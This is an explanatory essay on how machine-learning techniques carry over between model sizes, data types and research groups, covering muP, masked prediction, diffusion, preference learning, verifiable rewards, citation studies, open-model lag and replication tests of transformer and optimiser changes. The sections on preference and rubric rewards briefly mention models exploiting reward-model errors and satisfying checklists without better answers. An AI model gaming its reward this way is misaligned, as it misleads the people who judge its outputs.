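A learning rate tuned on a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 and varied their width, the number of values in each layer. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between a width of 256 and a width of 8,192. Teams can't find the right rate by trial and error at full size, because they can often train their largest model only once.

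Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of the n values in the layer before it. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows with √n. Training changes the weights in ways that line up with the inputs, so the effects of those changes add up and grow with n. If Adam changes every weight by about α, making the previous layer 16 times as wide makes the change in each value about 16 times as large.

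Yang and colleagues' solution, maximal update parametrisation (muP), rescales each group of weights so that one step has about the same effect at any width n. For Adam, the rules are:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | does not depend on n | does not depend on n |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/n, as usual | proportional to 1/n instead of constant |
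| Output layer | proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n | proportional to 1/n instead of constant |

The input layer is different because widening the network does not change the number of pixels or words that enter it. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would therefore leave the input layer barely learning. In a transformer, muP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, because queries and keys become correlated during training and their dot products grow faster with d than those of random vectors.

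Suppose a team finds that 0.01 is the best learning rate at a width of 256 and then builds a model with a width of 4,096. It would keep 0.01 for the input layer and use 0.01/16, or about 0.0006, for the hidden layers.

Yang and colleagues used this method to transfer settings from a model of width 256 to a version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning the small model, which was 168 times smaller, took 7% of the compute of the full training run. The large model's loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The comparison is flawed because, as they disclose, the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the new model used more precise arithmetic.

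Their smaller tests were cleaner. For German-to-English translation, they compared tuning a quarter-width model with tuning the full model directly, using the same total compute. The median BLEU score was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied the small model's settings without muP, training failed. They also tested the method on ResNets for images, so this technique too was used in several fields from the start.

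The rules of muP apply to any modality, but Yang and colleagues warn that the settings found with them may need to change for different data or tasks. Dropout and weight decay, which they treat as ways of limiting memorisation, do not transfer well even between model sizes, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is. Apte found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training steps, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate.

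New architectures require new derivations of μP. In a mixture-of-experts model, the part that assigns tokens to experts follows a different rule from the experts. Using these rules, Apte found that a learning rate of about 0.02 was at or near the best at widths of 128, 256 and 512. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* extended the method to image generators in 2025, three years after Yang and colleagues' paper.

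### Predicting the missing part

Labels are expensive, so researchers look for training objectives that need only raw data. Language models predict the next token. BERT, which Google published in October 2018, instead hid 15% of the tokens in a text and predicted them from the words on both sides. Both objectives seem applicable to any data that can be split into parts. In 2016, before BERT, researchers had trained networks to predict the next pixel of an image and the next sample of a sound recording.

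Predicting hidden parts of the input needed more changes. Speech has no natural tokens, so wav2vec 2.0, a speech system from June 2020, hid stretches of its internal representation of a recording and learned to tell the correct sound unit from wrong ones. Later that year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried training their vision transformer to predict hidden patches of images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about 2 percentage points over training from scratch, but pre-training on labelled images was still 4 points better.

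Strong results on images came in November 2021, when Kaiming He and his co-authors hid 75% of the patches. Neighbouring patches look so alike that a network can fill small gaps by copying colours and textures, but when most of the picture is missing, it has to learn something about the objects. The idea took three years to spread from text to images, and raising the hidden share from the 15% used for text was a large part of the solution.

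In *DABS*, Tamkin, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked whether one objective could work for every kind of data without such changes. They noted that a popular objective for photographs relies on distorting colours, which makes it useless for black-and-white x-rays. Their benchmark covered seven kinds of data. Entrants could use a different input layer for each, but had to keep the rest of the architecture, the objective and the method of adapting to new tasks the same.

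They also built two objectives that met these rules, both of which work on the vectors the input layer produces. e-Mix blends two examples, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and trains the network to give the blend an output that resembles each example in proportion to its share. ShED shuffles 15% of the vectors within an example and trains the network to find the ones that moved. After this pre-training, a simple classifier used the network's outputs for labelled tasks. The scores are mostly percentages of correct answers.

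| Kind of data | No pre-training | e-Mix | ShED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
| English text | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| Speech | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| Text in several languages | 58.1 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| Chest x-rays | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Images with captions | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |

Pre-training helped in nearly every case, but Tamkin and colleagues describe many of the gains as modest compared with specialised methods. The e-Mix objective, which comes from image research, gave the best results on photographs, while ShED, which adapts a method for text, did so on English text. These results suggest that an objective can run on any data and still reflect assumptions from the field where it began. The networks were small, however, so the results do not rule out a universal objective at larger scale.

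### Diffusion

Diffusion has travelled further than most objectives because it needs only a way to add noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and others introduced it in 2015, with ideas from statistical physics, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made it work well for images in June 2020. During training, a program mixes an example x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ā_t x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) ε

Here ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so x_t ranges from an almost clean example to almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. Generation starts from pure noise and uses these predictions at each step.

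The formula works directly on any data made up of continuous numbers, such as the positions of atoms or the movements of a robot arm. The table lists influential systems, several of which had less successful predecessors.

| Data | System and date | Time since June 2020 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | WaveGrad and DiffWave, September 2020 | 3 months | A network for one-dimensional waveforms |
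| Protein structures | RFdiffusion, December 2022 | 2½ years | Separate noise for the position and orientation of each amino acid |
| Robot actions | Diffusion Policy, March 2023 | 2 years 9 months | Short sequences of movements; few denoising steps, to react in time |
| Text | LLaDA, February 2025 | 4 years 8 months | Hidden tokens in place of numerical noise |

RFdiffusion uses a training objective from image generation, but its training started from the weights of a network that already predicted protein structures. Starting from random weights gave much worse results.

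Diffusion was hardest to apply to text because words are not continuous. There is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", so researchers needed another way to corrupt the data. LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and learns to restore them. This is close to BERT's objective, except that BERT hides a fixed 15%. In its developers' tests, LLaDA was competitive with a conventional model of the same size, so diffusion can work for text, but it did not show the clear advantage it had for images.

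### Learning from human preferences

Pre-training produces a model that imitates its data. To make the model do what people want, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which each output gets a score and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. The method works with any kind of output, as long as someone supplies the scores.

For many tasks people can't write down a scoring rule, though they can say which of two results they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this in June 2017 to train programs for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that fitted their choices:

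probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

For example, if A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model then scored far more behaviour than people could have watched.

The formula isn't specific to video, and researchers at OpenAI, where several of the original team worked, applied it to text in September 2019, a little over two years later. They had to add a penalty for straying too far from the original language model, because otherwise the model could produce strange text that the reward model happened to score highly. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, too much optimisation also raised the reward model's scores while people liked the summaries less. By 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

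Later variants spread between fields faster. Direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, appeared for language models in May 2023, and a version for image generators followed in November. The original method uses the exact probability that a language model gives for a piece of text. A diffusion model does not give an exact probability for a finished picture, so the image version uses an approximation based on how well the model removes noise.

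### Learning from answers that a program can check

The rules of a game determine who has won, so a program that plays it can be scored without human judgement. AlphaGo used such scores to improve by playing against itself. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests can also be scored automatically. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained using such scores on mathematics, code and other questions with definite answers. An experimental version that skipped the usual training on worked examples improved from about 16% to over 70% on a demanding school mathematics competition.

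DeepSeek had described the optimisation method a year earlier, in its work on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an answer is:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers a signal of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the two right answers more likely. Only the reward depends on the subject, so moving from mathematics to code mainly means replacing the answer key with a program that runs the tests.

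If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help, which is why developers apply it to models that have already learned a great deal in pre-training. Slow evaluation is another obstacle. DeepSeek reported that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and that R1 had improved little at them as a result.

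Many other tasks have no answer key, and no program can reliably determine whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek went back to a reward model based on preferences, but used it sparingly because the model being trained tended to exploit its errors. For medical and scientific questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a second model to grade each answer against a checklist written for that question. This extends the method to answers that are partly checkable, but a model can learn to satisfy the checklist without giving a better answer. Although the optimisation method moves easily to a new field, researchers often have to build a trustworthy score there from scratch.

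## How a technique travels between research groups, and what holds it back

Muon went from speed contests to a trillion-parameter model in under a year. It would not have spread so far so quickly because of its design alone. It also helped that Keller Jordan's group released the code publicly and that anyone could check the results in contests with fixed rules. When a company keeps a method to itself, others may have to rediscover it.

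### Papers, code and libraries

Machine-learning researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint before a journal or conference publishes it, so anyone can read about the idea and main results within a day. Released code adds details that papers often leave out, such as how the researchers set the starting weights, and saves others from rebuilding the method from a description.

To see whether research now spreads faster, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach the 25th citation fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. For the most-cited fifth of computer vision papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400 over the 2010s.

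Li and colleagues credit preprints and shared code, but they did not test this explanation. The field also grew enormously, so there were more authors to cite each new paper. A paper from 2023 appears in the count only if it reached 25 citations within a year or two, which lowers the average for recent years.

Most researchers use a software library instead of writing their own code for attention or Adam. Once the library's maintainers add a technique, every user can try it by changing a line or two of code. Two of the most-cited papers that Li and colleagues list describe the libraries PyTorch (7,370 citations) and Hugging Face's Transformers (5,919). Groups that study language, images and proteins can all use PyTorch, so when its maintainers added Muon, they made the optimiser available to people who may never have read about it.

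Software libraries run fastest on the chips their developers optimise them for, which are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examined advertisements from six Chinese companies and concluded that the companies still relied on Nvidia, although they were exploring domestic alternatives. Laboratories in different countries can run each other's code much more easily when they use the same type of chip.

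### The hardware lottery

Dependence on the same chips also holds some ideas back. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this effect in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. She used the term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks were an early example of a technique held back by hardware. Researchers were training convolutional networks by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors did too few operations at once to make large ones practical. GPUs, which manufacturers developed for video games, could do the many simple parallel calculations that neural networks need. Hooker compares two experiments on recognising cats in images. In 2012 one group used 16,000 conventional processor cores, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

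The transformer succeeded because its parallel training suits GPUs much better than the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for images, were less successful. Some of their operations ran slowly on existing chips, so few groups could test them at a large scale.

The lottery tends to reinforce itself. Once most developers use transformers, chip designers and library maintainers have good reason to speed up the operations that transformers need. A rival architecture then has to perform well despite years of engineering that favors transformers. Nobody has run the neglected ideas at full scale, so it is hard to say how many were good. But the disadvantage is not always permanent. Recurrent layers have returned in hybrid language models, and the Muon optimizer spread to very large models even though existing software did not suit it at first.

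### Benchmarks and people

A benchmark shows researchers which methods are worth copying, even if it doesn't explain how they work. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a convolutional network trained on two GPUs had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Every entry was tested on the same photographs, so the result was hard to dismiss as a product of favourable data. Li and colleagues suspect that standard test sets are one reason the leading vision papers gather citations so quickly.

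People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which ideas a laboratory tried and abandoned, or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere, Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA molecules. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there can change employers within weeks, though trade-secret law still forbids taking code or documents. How much knowledge spreads this way is largely guesswork, because there is no record of what people remember.

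### Open weights and distillation

When a company releases a model's weights, others can download, use and modify the model. They need to know its architecture to run it, so the release makes that public too, but much of the training recipe may stay private. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers seldom share their training data and code. Some publish a technical report that describes part of the recipe, including the optimiser, but a report rarely lists everything the developers tried that failed.

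Distillation lets a developer copy what a rival's model can do without learning how the rival built it. The developer sends the rival's model many prompts through its paid interface, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. This can begin as soon as the rival's model goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but violations can be hard to detect.

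Distillation requires a large but manageable amount of text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model with a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. Its developers could have built such a dataset from another model's outputs, and ten times as much would be reasonable. Using the outputs well is harder, because researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher model unexpectedly make the student worse. Interconnects calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem". A laboratory therefore needs considerable skill to copy a rival through distillation.

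### What citations show about spread

Citations are the most convenient record of how ideas move between fields. Ochiai and Matsuo used them to estimate what deep learning changed, using a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group, so that trends common to both cancel out. For example, if the share of neural-network papers on speech that cite vision research rises by 20 percentage points, and the share among other speech papers rises by 3, the estimated effect is 17 points.

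One study measured the effect of the 2012 ImageNet result by comparing papers from 2007–2011 with papers from 2013–2017. It covered 318,061 papers from 39 conferences and other venues, and used those tagged "neural network" as the affected group. Deep learning raised the number of publications by an estimated 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing, but by only 4–6% in the other four fields. Citations from speech recognition to vision rose by 17.4 percentage points, and those from language processing to vision by 7.1.

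Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Ochiai and Matsuo tested this using the years before 2012. For publication numbers, most fields failed the test and only classical AI passed. The estimates of 42% and 35% are therefore better read as growth that accompanied deep learning than as its measured effect. Citations from language to vision also failed, but citations from speech to vision passed, so they are the study's strongest evidence that methods crossed between fields.

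Li and colleagues divided the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if authors chose papers at random, given the size of each field. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Over the whole period, vision papers cited other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected, and language papers cited other language papers 4.6 times as often. The only cross-field ratio above 1 was for citations from vision to machine learning, at 1.1. But over time, the ratio for citations to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 for vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 for language papers.

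The ratios also depend on how the fields are defined. Li and colleagues assigned each paper to a field by its conference. Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer in a paper on translation, but at a machine-learning conference, so when a vision paper cites it, the citation counts as vision borrowing from machine learning rather than from language research.

Researchers in language processing seem to borrow mostly from within computer science. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing. Of these, 81.8% went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology. Computer science's share was only about 54% in 1990. The share going to other papers on language processing also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020.

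A field can devote a growing share of its citations to its own papers without taking in fewer outside ideas. Once language researchers have adapted a method from another field, later authors may cite the adaptation instead of the original. Wahle and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the trend, though they could not say why it was so much stronger in language processing than elsewhere.

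Citations are an even weaker guide to what people use. An author may cite a method only to say that a new one beats it. An engineer may use Adam every day through a library without citing anyone, and companies that keep their methods private leave no citations.

Another approach is to search for the names of techniques. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts for 255 names and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. These made up 15% of all papers in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine. The list includes old statistical methods such as linear regression, so the totals don't measure the spread of neural networks alone. In pharmacology, "GPT" is usually a liver enzyme, so the researchers excluded it there. A search of abstracts will also miss most optimisers and training settings, because authors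 seldom mention them there.

### How much developers differ

If methods spread quickly and completely, two developers with the same training compute should get similar results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models because the data did not include the extra compute these models use to work through a problem before answering.

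Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They adjusted each score for guessing and converted the resulting fraction y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Then they fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, while the developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Mertens and colleagues converted an effect into a compute-efficiency gain by dividing it by β and raising 10 to the result. They estimated β at 0.789 and the effect of the last period at 0.692, so the shared gain was 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5 times. Nearly all of it came by the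 middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and their estimates show no further shared gain after that.

The differences between developers were larger. The table shows each developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. Mertens and colleagues state the figures for Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and the others are calculated from their coefficients.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Clearly different from 1? |
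|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 times | yes |
| 01-AI | about 23 times | yes |
| xAI | about 13 times | no |
| OpenAI | about 10 times | no |
| Anthropic | about 9 times | no |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | about 7 times | yes |
| Google | about 6 times | yes |
| Meta | about 5 times | weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | no |

The often-quoted 61-fold difference in compute efficiency is between Nvidia and small developers. The difference between Nvidia and DeepSeek is about 27-fold. Models from the same company also differed, with those at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

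This "secret sauce" may not all be secret, because the regression cannot separate a secret method from one that a company published but others did not adopt, or from training data that happened to suit the test. Nvidia, for example, openly described how it made Minitron 4B, one of its small models in the study. It cut down a larger model and trained what remained to imitate the original. Part of Minitron's apparent efficiency therefore comes from compute spent on the larger model, which the study does not count. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies best known for secrecy, are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. The data included few of their models, and the compute figures for large proprietary models were estimated by outsiders.

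Among the highest-scoring models, compute mattered far more than these differences. Llama 2 70B led in the first period. GPT-4.5 led in the last, using almost 5,000 times as much training compute, and its log-odds of a correct answer were 2.5 higher. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 was relative to other Meta models. This calculation assumes that ten times more compute raises the log-odds equally for every developer. If a company's private methods made its compute more effective at large scale, some of the gain attributed to compute could be due to those methods.

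### How far open models lag

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly measures how long a lead lasts and how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes freely available. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

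Other comparisons give longer lags. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for a test they have never seen. However, the private tests may exaggerate the lag if outside companies host the open models badly.

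A lag measured at one level of ability can also look short when the leaders are far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. How long open models will take to reach 60 won't be known until one does.

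### Short lags despite large differences in efficiency

Open models can stay within months of the leaders even though developers differ greatly in efficiency. Capability depends on effective compute, so a developer with less compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese and open-model companies can do this through distillation and talent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

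Epoch AI's figures for four models show how different the routes to a similar score can be.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

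Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both closed models speculative, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the difference would still be wide even if the figures were far off. Kimi also came out six months later, so its developers could use what others had learned in between.

Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold each year, or about 2.2-fold every four months. A follower with a tenth of their compute must be about 4.6 times as efficient as they are to stay only four months behind. If it were equally efficient, it would be a year behind. A short lag is therefore compatible with a large difference in efficiency, and a follower with much less compute must be much more efficient to keep the lag short.

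The two kinds of estimate also describe different companies. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag covers only the best open model at any time, while the factor of 61 uses small developers as its baseline, most of them far behind the frontier. On the same assumption of tenfold growth, a developer with the leaders' compute but one sixty-first of their efficiency would be about 21 months behind.

A model that catches up in capability doesn't necessarily use the same methods, either. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, using an optimisation method it had described before o1-preview came out. The most useful thing for a rival to know may have been that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, which OpenAI had shown. Matching OpenAI's results took longer, and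 on the machine-learning tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

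## Controlled tests of whether improvements carry over

The transformer, Adam and diffusion all spread well beyond the fields where they began, but they are a biased sample, because people write about techniques that succeeded elsewhere and mostly forget the ones that didn't. To find out how often improvements carry over, several groups have each tested many published ones in a single codebase, keeping everything else as constant as they could.

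### Over 40 modifications in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the leading language models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt over 40 of these changes in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings in nearly every case and kept either the number of parameters or the compute roughly constant. The team trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarising and answering factual questions. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

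Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly of these kinds:

- minor changes, such as a different normalisation or activation function (the simple curve a network applies to its numbers between multiplications)
- changes that add parameters or slow the model down, such as mixture-of-experts layers or extra depth
- designs whose inventors had first built them in the codebase that the team used for the test

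SwiGLU, a gated activation function, was among the best. It lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0.

Narang and colleagues considered several possible reasons why so few changes worked. To check their code for mistakes, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct. Unusual code was an unlikely explanation, because one of the transformer's inventors had written it and others had obtained leading results with it. Unusual tasks were also an unlikely explanation, because the tasks covered most common uses of the transformer in language processing. They concluded that many changes probably depend on details of the code or task for which they were developed.

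Poor settings were harder to rule out as a cause of the disappointing results. The team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt. The best cut the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should not need such careful tuning. That is a reasonable standard for a change meant to spread, but one case cannot show that the other designs would still have fallen short after tuning.

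### Telling an improvement from luck

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* lists 20 modifications, but that includes the unmodified baseline, so 19 were tested. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was the average score on 12 downstream tests, which assess abilities such as answering science questions rather than how well a model predicts text.

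Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different scores. To measure this variation, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The average is 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.208 percentage points. They then measured how many standard deviations each modification's score was from that average. Softpick, a form of attention that sets small attention weights to exactly zero, scored 49.22%, about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. They treat gains of less than about half a percentage point as possible luck.

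Testing many modifications also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 19 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted chance for each test by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.26%.

| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Before correction | After correction |
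|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 6 | 2 |
| No clear difference | 7 | 12 |
| Worse than the baseline | 6 | 5 |

The two remaining modifications were Softpick and HybridNorm, which normalises the numbers at different points in the two halves of each layer. When Zhao and colleagues moved to 3 billion parameters without changing the settings, training with HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, from all three random starting points they tried. They think HybridNorm lets the numbers inside the network vary more with depth, which was manageable in the smaller model's 24 layers but not in the larger model's 28. Two other modifications also broke down at this size, although both had already done badly at 1.2 billion parameters.

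Ten models finished training at 3 billion parameters: the baseline, seven promising modifications and two that had clearly failed before. All seven promising modifications beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, and the other two failed again. But the ranking changed considerably. Softpick, the best at 1.2 billion parameters, came sixth, and a combination that had been indistinguishable from noise came first.

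"One survivor out of 19" is probably too harsh a summary. A strict correction also rejects small improvements that are real, and the results at 3 billion suggest that it did. But the team trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would have made all seven modifications look better. The evidence for the survivor is also weaker than it looks in the table, because three runs give only a rough idea of the noise. When Zhao and colleagues compared three runs of Softpick with three of the baseline, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was 0.53%, which would miss the corrected threshold of 0.26%. The study is better evidence that large, dependable gains are rare than for any exact count.

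### How a weak baseline flatters a new optimiser

Papers that propose a new optimiser often claim that it trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims by separately tuning 11 optimisers, including AdamW. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's final loss against the number of training tokens, and used it to work out how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. If a new optimiser reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

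Several of the original papers had taken AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by tuning only its learning rate. Compared with the untuned version, a new optimiser that was no faster than tuned AdamW could appear up to twice as fast, and one that was really 1.2 times as fast could appear up to 2.4 times as fast. Small mistakes in tuning matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

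Using the same settings for both optimisers is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion. Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because the ranking may change as the learning rate falls towards the end.

Both groups found real gains from Muon and a related method called SOAP, but they disagree about larger models.

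| Model size | Speed-up over tuned AdamW, Wen and colleagues | Speed-up over tuned AdamW, Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (130 or 190 million parameters) | up to 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Middle sizes | about 1.3 | about 1.4 |
| Largest (1.2 or 1.4 billion parameters) | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found no benefit from Muon over AdamW on downstream tests, where the averages were 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. From their fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

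The disagreement may come partly from how each group chose settings for models too large to tune fully. Wen and colleagues extrapolated settings from smaller models, and for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate. They checked these settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay also has to shrink as a model gets wider. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. Some of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured could therefore reflect poor settings for Muon rather than a limit of the method.

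The ranking of optimisers is also unstable. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix and MARS, which both build on AdamW. SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind in longer ones. Wen and colleagues, who had found Muon better than MARS, think much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from batch size, because Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with far smaller batches.

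The largest comparison, Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, used models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at 30 billion parameters, contrary to the prediction for 7 billion. Its advantage was clearest with very large batches, which let more processors share the work. Downstream results were mixed. At 72 billion parameters, with batches twice as large as AdamW's, Muon averaged higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). The Nvidia team matched the size of the optimisers' updates instead of fully tuning each optimiser, and did not report a speed-up factor comparable to those in the table.

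### Failure across code, tasks and scale

A reported failure to carry over can have quite different causes. Sometimes a method works in one group's code but not in another's. Semenov and colleagues found that SOAP's advantage over AdamW in a 583-million-parameter model depended on settings that popular codebases supply by default. With a higher weight decay, a lower final learning rate and one extra term removed from the loss, AdamW did better. An incomplete implementation can also make a method look worse than it is. Zhao and colleagues implemented only part of HyperConnections, a design with several parallel paths between layers, because their shared code did not provide the inputs that the rest required. The poor score of this partial version is therefore weak evidence about the full design.

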